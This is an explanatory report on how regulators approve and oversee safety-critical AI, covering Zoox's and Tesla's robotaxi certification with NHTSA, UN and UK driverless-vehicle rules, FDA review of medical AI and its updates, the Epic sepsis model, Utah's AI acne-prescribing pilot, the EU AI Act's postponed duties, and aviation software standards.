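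To charge passengers, Zoox needed a different exemption. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March and took comments until 10 April. In July NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle for two years from parts of eight standards, which cover wipers, mirrors and brakes as well as window glass and crash protection. The legal ground was that the standards would otherwise keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met them. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public. It must publish maps of where they operate, keep its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA will set the permitted operations in separate authorisations, which it can widen as the software matures. It can also withdraw the exemption.

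Morrison said the vehicle's systems clearly performed better than the waived standards require, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". That caution was justified, as Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles the same month because the software might not detect heavy smoke. Morrison had also just warned all developers that driverless cars were getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

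The exemption therefore gives NHTSA close oversight of Zoox's software, but only because the vehicle lacks equipment such as a brake pedal. Waymo's cars have pedals, so Waymo needs no exemption and isn't subject to these conditions. NHTSA can still investigate any company's software for defects, but it can order a recall only after finding one.

### Tesla's self-certification

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified it without applying for an exemption and began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists the matters to examine, including Tesla's reasons for treating some standards as inapplicable. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after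 launch* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA investigates only certifications that it thinks might break the rules.

Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, but an exemption would limit production to 2,500 a year. The 1,000 vehicles for the launch would have fit within that limit, but applying would have meant waiting for a decision, and NHTSA might have imposed conditions like Zoox's, including the ban on sales. Tesla plans to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

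The legal dispute is about the word "applicable", because a maker certifies only that a car meets all applicable standards. According to Gear Live (2026), Tesla's reading is that a rule about brake pedals cannot bind a car that has no brake pedal. A more persuasive version is that the rule sets out how a human driver must be able to work the brakes, so it has no purpose in a car where software does all the driving. Zoox's letter lends this some support. In it, Zoox points out that NHTSA had already recognised that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls are not required, and argues that this could make the other requirements look ambiguous.

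The wording favours NHTSA's reading. Under the brake standard, service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance with this provision without a foot control. Tesla's reading would also let the manufacturer decide when software can adequately replace required equipment. If the mirror standard does not apply, for example, no other federal standard requires Tesla to show that its cameras and software detect what is behind the car as well as a driver using mirrors would.

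In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that can only drive themselves. These cars would still have to stop within the same distances, according to EVwire. Tesla can cite the proposal as evidence that a pedal would not make a Cybercab safer. But the proposal also suggests that the current rule applies to the Cybercab, since NHTSA would otherwise have little reason to change it. NHTSA is working on eight such changes and insists that existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

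Tesla may instead have relied on temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the car with such controls attached, and whether Tesla counted them in the certification. If it did, it has to explain how removing them is compatible with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA has not said that Tesla counted them.

These questions were among 21 in an order NHTSA issued on 10 September. Tesla had to answer under oath and hand over any evidence that the car fails a standard, even from tests Tesla considered invalid. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, notes that NHTSA also cited the law against false certificates. A manufacturer breaks that law if, using reasonable care, it would have had reason to know that its certificate was false or misleading. Tesla could argue that its reading of the rules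 was reasonable, but after Zoox's long dispute it can hardly claim that NHTSA's reading was a surprise.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond and got until 30 October. It marked its whole response as confidential business information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), so NHTSA can assess Tesla's legal argument but outsiders cannot. NHTSA had announced no violation by 23 October. Zoox also kept its technical attachments confidential in 2025, but it made its legal position public, and anyone could comment on its later application.

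Tesla has publicly stressed its cooperation with NHTSA. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors before the launch that the company had been "open and honest" with the agency about the Cybercab for years, and called it a partner.

NHTSA's decision will reveal little about how safely the Cybercab drives, because a car can drive well or badly whether or not it complies with the pedal rule. NHTSA's other investigations of Tesla's software are more relevant. They concern crashes in fog and sun glare, one of which killed a pedestrian, and dozens of incidents in which cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

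### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Unlike the American standards, they cover the driving itself. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This requirement is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since crash statistics do not separate competent drivers from the rest.

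The maker must have an audited safety management system, which is a set of standing procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. The software will change many times after approval, and an authority that cannot retest every version has to rely partly on the company's own process. However, an auditor may see good procedures that staff ignore when a deadline approaches.

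**Safety case.** The maker has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and "unreasonable" leaves room for judgement.

**Credible simulation.** Makers may use simulated driving as evidence only if they show that the simulator reliably predicts how the real car behaves. Suppose the simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian, but in the same test on a track the real car stops only 0.9 metres short on average. The simulator overstates the gap by 0.6 metres, so a simulated stop less than 0.6 metres short of a pedestrian could be a collision on the road. The maker would have to correct the simulator or allow for the error.

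On a track, testers can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, without endangering anyone. Road tests show how the car copes with unscripted traffic. Both can expose common faults, as well as errors in the simulator.

**Monitoring in service.** The maker must keep measuring how its cars perform after release and report the results. Each car must also store safety-relevant data so that investigators can find out what the system was doing before a crash. Monitoring is the main source of evidence about rare failures, but the authority depends on the maker to collect and report that evidence.

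At the same meeting, the forum amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they also work for automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. The amendments address the kind of problem behind the Cybercab dispute, in which the company launched its car before the regulator had finished changing the rules.

The forum adopted the new rules in two legal forms because its members approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement on type approval, whose parties include the EU, Japan and the UK but not the United States, Canada or China. Countries that apply the Regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can use one approval in many markets. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. This regulation contains technical requirements but no system of approvals,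 so it also suits countries that use self-certification.

The Global Technical Regulation binds carmakers only once a country adopts it into its own law and sets a date for it to apply. A country that votes for the regulation has to begin considering it under its own lawmaking procedures, but may decide not to adopt it. In the United States, NHTSA would have to write the requirements into a federal standard, and carmakers would then certify their own compliance.

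The UN Regulation binds manufacturers that seek approval under it. It is more likely to take effect in early 2027 than about a month after the vote, because parties to the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new Regulation. UN News expected the new rules to take effect on the earlier date.

### Britain's authorisation scheme

Britain is adding a national scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, usually the vehicle's maker or software developer, must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If there is nobody on board to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

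The authorities can fine the responsible company or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Boeing's employees had no comparable duty to report the test pilot's slow response to MCAS.

Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government brought forward permits for small passenger services to spring 2026 and planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The permits let companies and officials gain experience before the main rules are final, but they may make it harder to set rules that an existing service would fail.

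### What UL 4600 asks for

A law that requires a safety case may not specify what the maker must put in it. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published by the American organisation UL in 2020, provides much of this detail. Under the standard, the safety case must cover the whole vehicle and everything that keeps it safe without a human driver, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance, remote staff and the behaviour of passengers and pedestrians. The standard also contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the maker must address each item or explain why it does not apply. Zoox's recall shows why such lists are useful, since engineers will test for heavy smoke only if someone thinks of it.

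The standard also calls for measurements that would reveal a false claim before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a safety case claims that the car loses track of a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second at most once every 10,000 miles. If this happens five times in the fleet's first 10,000 miles, the claim is probably wrong, even if there has been no crash.

UL 4600 sets no minimum number of test miles and no acceptable level of risk, so a company can follow it and still choose a lenient safety target. The standard requires an independent assessment, but American law does not require companies to comply with it, so a company in a hurry can skip the assessment and advertise that it was "guided by" the standard.

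### What a company in a hurry can skip

Self-certification saves the most time. Zoox had to prepare an application and then wait almost five months between its publication and the decision. Tesla self-certified, so it had no application to prepare and no decision to wait for.

The fines for a false certification are modest for a large company. NHTSA told Tesla that failing to answer its questions could cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to Scott (2026), *NHTSA Presses Tesla*. American law allows a penalty of the same size for each car that breaks the standards, with the same maximum. For 1,000 Cybercabs, that would be up to $28 million. The fine reaches its maximum at about 5,000 cars, so for a million cars it would come to about $139 each.

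A recall could cost much more, because Tesla would have to fix or replace the cars, and adding a brake pedal to a car designed without one may be impractical. But the maker can ask NHTSA to excuse a violation that has no real effect on safety, and the agency might find that hard to refuse while it is repealing the rule. NHTSA has also proposed letting its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted. This would help a company whose finished cars are waiting for a decision, but it would also reduce the risk of building cars before applying. Investors may be a stronger deterrent. Tesla's shares fell nearly 6% the day after the launch, although Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, also attributes the fall to a disappointing update on the Cybercab.

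A company must apply for an exemption, but it can then leave bad news out of its reports on the service. If NHTSA finds out, it can withdraw the exemption and stop the service, which is a more immediate threat than a fine after years of argument. California used a similar power over state permits against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

Type approval makes it hardest for a company to skip evidence altogether. The company can still seek out the least demanding authority, since other countries will accept that authority's approval. It can also tailor the car to the known tests, as Volkswagen did with conventional software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The deception has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion since American regulators exposed it in 2015. Random road tests and monitoring in service make that kind of cheating harder.

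Prior approval can also delay safety improvements. If an authority has to approve every important change, a company that discovers its cars cannot detect smoke may have to wait to install a fix. The authority could allow urgent repairs immediately and review them afterwards, while the company keeps the affected cars off the road or away from the conditions that cause the fault. The authority would need to define "urgent" clearly, because a company in a hurry has an incentive to describe any update as a safety fix.

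## Approving medical AI and its updates

Like vehicle regulators, medical regulators have to weigh control over updates against the delay that reviewing them causes. Since 2022, US law has partly solved this problem by letting the FDA approve some updates in advance, when it first reviews a device.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall into the middle one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

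| Route | Used for | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls that the FDA sets | 40 (2.5%) |
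| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence shows that the device itself is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries when the agency updated it on 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Authorisations rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025. The true total is probably higher than the list shows, because the FDA finds these devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

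Under 510(k), the maker picks an older device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. Any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. For software that reads scans, the main evidence is often its performance on stored images. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering questions. For AI devices cleared in 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days.

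Comparing a device with its predicate does not show whether either one helps patients. It can also gradually lower standards. If each new device could be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, sensitivity could fall from 94% to 84% over five generations without any reviewer seeing a large drop.

A device that takes the De Novo route has no predicate, so its maker needs more evidence of its own. LumineticsCore, the first AI system to diagnose a disease without a doctor reading the result, came to market this way in 2018. It looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other makers can use that device as a predicate and take the quicker route.

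In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of software from 510(k) review. Under the proposal, a company that already had a clearance could have released similar products without a new one if it monitored them after release. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey summarises its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the agency had put every submission for one type of detection software on hold, each time partly because of flaws in the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies that made these submissions already had a clearance for similar software.

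Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This is a strong objection to relying on users to catch errors. The holds are weaker evidence, because they show that reviewers found problems in the submissions but not how many patients those problems would have harmed. The FDA's update log, *CDRH New* (2026), lists another notice about exempting such software on 16 September, so the April refusal may not be final.

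### Approving an update before it exists

The FDA suggested that makers use a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version, which this guidance replaced, describes the steps in detail.

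First, the maker lists a few specific changes that keep the device within its intended use, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner. For each change, the maker then sets out where the new data will come from, how the model will be retrained, which test the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update. As in AMLAS, the developers must not see the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals. Finally, the maker assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together.

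After authorisation, the maker can install any listed change without asking the FDA again, provided the change passes its test. The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. The comparison with the original keeps a series of small losses from adding up unnoticed.

One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so those below are invented. To pass, an update must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity must rule out a loss of 3 percentage points or more. The maker tests two candidate updates.

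| | Original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected, out of 1,000 | 900 | 895 | 880 |
| Change in sensitivity (95% interval) | | −0.5 points (−2.1 to +1.1) | −2.0 points (−3.7 to −0.3) |
| False alarms in 2,000 stable patient-days | 600 | 440 | 300 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The intervals assume that update A and the original disagree on 65 of the emergencies, and that update B and the original disagree on 80. The maker can release update A with new labelling that states its performance. Update B halves the false alarms and loses only 2 points in the test, but the true loss could be as high as 3.7 points. The maker must record that update B failed and not install it.

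Some intensive care doctors might prefer update B, because staff who hear constant false alarms start to ignore them. The maker can make that argument to the FDA in a new submission, but it can't change the pass mark on its own. If it installed update B anyway, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

The guidance lets a maker repeat a test if an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. A team with a release date will be tempted to find such a cause. An update that should fail but has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. An auditor should therefore ask for the failed tests as well as the successful one.

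The plan also stops applying when a change turns out to give the software a new use. If the retrained alarm could predict instability before it began, the maker would need a new submission to advertise that ability, even if nothing had got worse. Similarly, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could move to new smartphones under a plan that specified the minimum camera, but a version for patients to use alone would need a separate review.

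Few makers use these plans so far. IntuitionLabs reports an industry count in which 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had one. Makers of the other devices need a new submission for any significant change, which gives them a reason to batch improvements or to decide that a change is not significant.

### Clinical testing and recalls

The public record shows little testing on patients. IntuitionLabs cites a review of the FDA's summaries for 691 devices. The summaries for only 1.6% of the devices, or about 11, cited a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the device. Summaries for fewer than 1% reported results for patients' health. Makers recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software defects.

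A second review covered all 903 devices on the list in August 2024, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory specialists. About 56% of the summaries described a clinical study of the device's performance, and almost a quarter stated that there had been none. Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had been tested prospectively, on patients enrolled for the purpose, and 12 in a randomised trial. Summaries leave out much of what makers send to the FDA, so some devices had better evidence than the public can see. Not every device needs a trial. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, a comparison with expert measurements on stored scans may be enough, but software that changes who gets treated first needs a test of its effect on patient outcomes.

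*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices, most often for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

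A decent trial would probably have revealed some of the faults that appeared within a year. But untested devices are common, so many recalled devices would lack testing even if testing made no difference. The study also found that publicly traded companies accounted for about half of the devices but over 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but recalls also depend on someone noticing the fault, and these companies may have more users to do so and more staff to handle complaints. As with the drugs approved close to FDA deadlines, the association between a lack of testing and recalls justifies closer scrutiny but does not show how much harm more testing would prevent.

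### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can also run a model for years without knowing how well it works on their own patients. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not reviewed it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

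In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital's chosen threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and in 88% of those the patient did not have sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

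Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That may explain part of the result, though tuning the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and can't improve how well the model ranks patients. The definition of sepsis probably mattered too, because Epic had trained the model on cases identified partly from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

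The timing of the model's predictions was another problem. In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, researchers discarded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, and the model then did about as well as chance. It had apparently been relying on signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as the tests they ordered. A validation on old records can easily miss this, because the records contain the doctors' actions as well as the patient's symptoms.

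Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, so the Michigan figures do not describe the current product. That year, the FDA issued guidance listing sepsis-warning software as an example of a medical device. In 2024 the agency authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis' Sepsis ImmunoScore, through its De Novo pathway.

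Hospitals' incentives have changed less. When a model comes with the record system, a hospital can switch it on at almost no cost, but validating it locally takes analysts, a few months of data and someone willing to switch the model off if it performs poorly.

### Software outside the FDA's remit

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from FDA oversight, including programs for hospital administration, electronic patient records, and wellness apps unrelated to treating a disease. The law also excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals. To be excluded, the software must display or analyse medical information and make recommendations to a professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the stroke software described earlier would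 need the FDA's authorisation. A program that lists suitable antibiotics, with the guideline and test results behind each suggestion, would probably not need it.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the rules for decision support software. It had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, because the law refers to recommendations, in the plural, for a professional to consider. Under the revised guidance, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service calls this and a similar change for wellness products "somewhat deregulatory". The FDA updated its answers to common questions about decision support in June.

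Forcing a program to invent a second option makes little sense when only one is good. But a single answer is also easier to accept without thinking, and the exclusion depends on professionals checking the advice. A doctor with four minutes per patient may not review the reasons even when able to. The rule covers what the software lets the doctor see. It doesn't require the maker to measure how often doctors overrule bad advice, although a trial with deliberately wrong recommendations could measure this.

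Generative AI is harder to classify because one chatbot can do administrative work, give wellness tips and suggest a diagnosis in the same conversation. The FDA had authorised no generative AI device as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August the agency published a discussion paper, summarised in AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, that proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Makers would first test the device's competence on benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical use. This resembles how doctors qualify, and some people want to go further and regulate such systems more like health professionals than devices.

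### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is already supervising an AI system much as a clinic supervises a new doctor. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting software from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangements in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

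If the doctor finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.6%. A 3% rate might be acceptable for mild errors, such as choosing a cream that works slowly, but rarer and more serious errors could easily go unseen. If the software gave one patient in 200 a drug that was unsafe for them, for example because of a pregnancy, there would be a 61% chance that the first 100 cases included no such error.

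The bound is also an average across all patients. If ten of the 100 patients had very dark skin, on which inflammation can look different, finding no errors in those ten cases would still be compatible with an error rate of about a quarter in that group. The doctor may also miss errors. A doctor who reads the software's notes cannot catch a fact the software never asked about, and after 60 good prescriptions may approve the next 40 quickly. For some patients, the doctor could choose a treatment before seeing the software's choice, which would give a less biased comparison.

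Until the 100th patient, the doctor can stop a bad prescription, but in the second stage the patient may already be using the drug when the prescription is checked. The weekly sample will also miss most errors. With 1,000 patients a week and an error rate of 2%, the software would make about 20 wrong prescriptions a week, and a sample of 20 would have a one in three chance of including any of them. A sample that size suits a low-risk product but would be far too small for heart drugs.

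If Nolla retrains the software, the count of clean cases should restart, or the company should have to pass a test fixed in advance, as under the FDA's change control plans. Limiting the software to acne and a short list of creams is sensible because it gives the state experience with an autonomous prescriber where most mistakes are reversible.

### Where doctors are scarce

Much of the case for faster approval rests on the care patients receive while they wait. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients, and it mentions communities with too little care. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, but that does not determine whether its argument is sound.

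Diabetic eye disease is a good example because early treatment can save a patient's sight. In a rural clinic with 1,000 diabetic patients, 100 might have the disease. If a specialist could examine everyone and found every case, software that detects 87% of cases would miss 13 that the specialist would find. But if only 40 of the 100 ever reached a specialist, the software would find 87 cases instead of 40. With a 10% false alarm rate, it would also refer about 90 healthy people, for a total of fewer than 180 referrals instead of 1,000. The software would find more disease whenever fewer than 87% of patients would otherwise be examined.

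A regulator that compares new software only with a specialist would miss this benefit. Harrison.ai made a similar point about the shortage of American radiologists. Opponents of its petition, including the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, replied that FDA review keeps out algorithms that perform poorly and could harm patients, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

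A shortage of specialists also removes the safeguards that make an early release tolerable. Michigan's teaching hospital had researchers who discovered that its sepsis model was failing. A rural clinic has nobody to check the software's readings of the photographs, and its patients may differ from those in the trial. If the software detected only 35% of cases there, it would do worse than the old service, and the patients it wrongly reassured might stop trying to see a specialist. The clinic could guard against this by having a specialist examine a small random sample of the patients the software clears. This would take some scarce appointments, but far fewer than examining everyone.

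## Certification under the EU AI Act and in aviation

The FDA could adapt an existing review process to medical AI. Certification under the EU's AI Act and certification of machine learning in aircraft both depend on technical standards that committees are still writing. The EU has responded by postponing the legal duties, while aviation regulators are withholding approval for the most critical uses.

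### High-risk systems and their makers' duties

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its safety duties on makers of "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its intended use, as it does for uses in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of one. Many medical devices and lifts are such products.

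A 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a lift more energy-efficient does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. The maker of a system on the list can also decide that the system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring makers who decide this to register their systems, but the Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley.

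The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training and test data, and write technical documentation. The system must log events, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The maker must also have a quality management system (standing procedures for design, testing and correction), monitor the system in use, and report serious incidents.

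Most of these duties are goals. The triage software from the earlier example would be high-risk because the list includes emergency patient triage, but the Act does not specify how many critically ill patients the software may miss.

### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. Sometimes this involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the work.

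| Type of system | Who assesses it | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring or credit | The maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

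If the triage software also counts as a medical device, its maker follows the procedure for medical devices. The amendment states this explicitly but is less clear about which of the two start dates would apply.

A harmonised standard is one that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a finished standard matches the Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on logging would create no presumption about accuracy. If an authority doubts a system that has this presumption, it has to show what is wrong with the system. A maker without a standard has to persuade the authority that its own methods are good enough.

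Some product laws also let makers assess their own products, without a notified body, if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makers of products with high-risk AI keep this option only if they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for AI. Without finished standards, more makers would need notified bodies, and the national arrangements for designating these bodies were also late.

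### The delay of 2026

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to begin.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. Standards, guidance and the national authorities were late, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still a draft in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

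Standards are voluntary, so companies could in principle have complied without them. A large company with its own safety engineers might have managed, but a small one could have paid for documentation and tests that a later standard made obsolete, which is a reasonable argument for some delay.

Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights, attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of protections. The rules for existing systems support this criticism, because the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. One unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

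Under the original timetable, a company that started selling a hiring program in November 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting them. If the company later finds that the program rejects too many qualified women, it has a reason not to fix the fault, because a redesign could end the exemption. Laws against discrimination still apply, but they do not require the company to test the program before selling it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

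The postponement for regulated products is longer but probably leaves a smaller gap in oversight, because a medical device still needs assessment under medical law in the meantime, while a hiring program may get no outside safety review.

### The state of the standards

EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, became available to companies as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC wrote the standard, which covers only the quality management system. A company can use it to show that it has a procedure for testing triage software, but not that the software passed a good enough test.

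The standards on the systems themselves are less far along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage that month, more than eight months late, and is listed for publication on 12 January 2027. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, was more than 15 months late and is listed for 30 May 2027.

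EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to use as a harmonised standard. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have it by early September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The new dates are fixed, so another delay to the standard would either leave companies without it or put legislators under pressure to postpone the duties again. The amendment also adds work by requiring the Commission to request standards that cover both the Act and the laws on particular products.

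The deadline has changed how the standards are written. Normally, national members comment on a draft and later vote on a final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) described an "exceptional and temporary measure" that allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the first round is positive. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious gap that a reviewer had already pointed out, leaving the Commission's review as the main safeguard before the standard gains legal effect. The EU Ombudsman has questioned the European Commission about how open the process is and who can take part.

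### Why DO-178C fits neural networks badly

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts aviation rules, which the European regulator EASA helps to draft. Aviation already has a detailed software standard, DO-178C, which EASA and the FAA accept.

Engineers who follow DO-178C trace each requirement to code and tests, and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the line does something outside the requirements. Engineers must do more of this work as the software's level rises from D to A.

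This check reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The network's code multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results, in much the same way for every input. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, point out that a single test can exercise all of that code. A network that mistakes helicopters for clouds would therefore get the same perfect score as one that recognises helicopters.

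Moving the network into the aircraft can also change it. Engineers train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small ones, which may round numbers differently. If a traffic warning sounds only when a score is above 0.50, and the conversion lowers the score from 0.503 to 0.497, the warning will not sound.

More testing can make up for some of this at the lower levels. The table applies the rule of three to the usual limits on how often each kind of failure may happen.

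| DO-178C level | Effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

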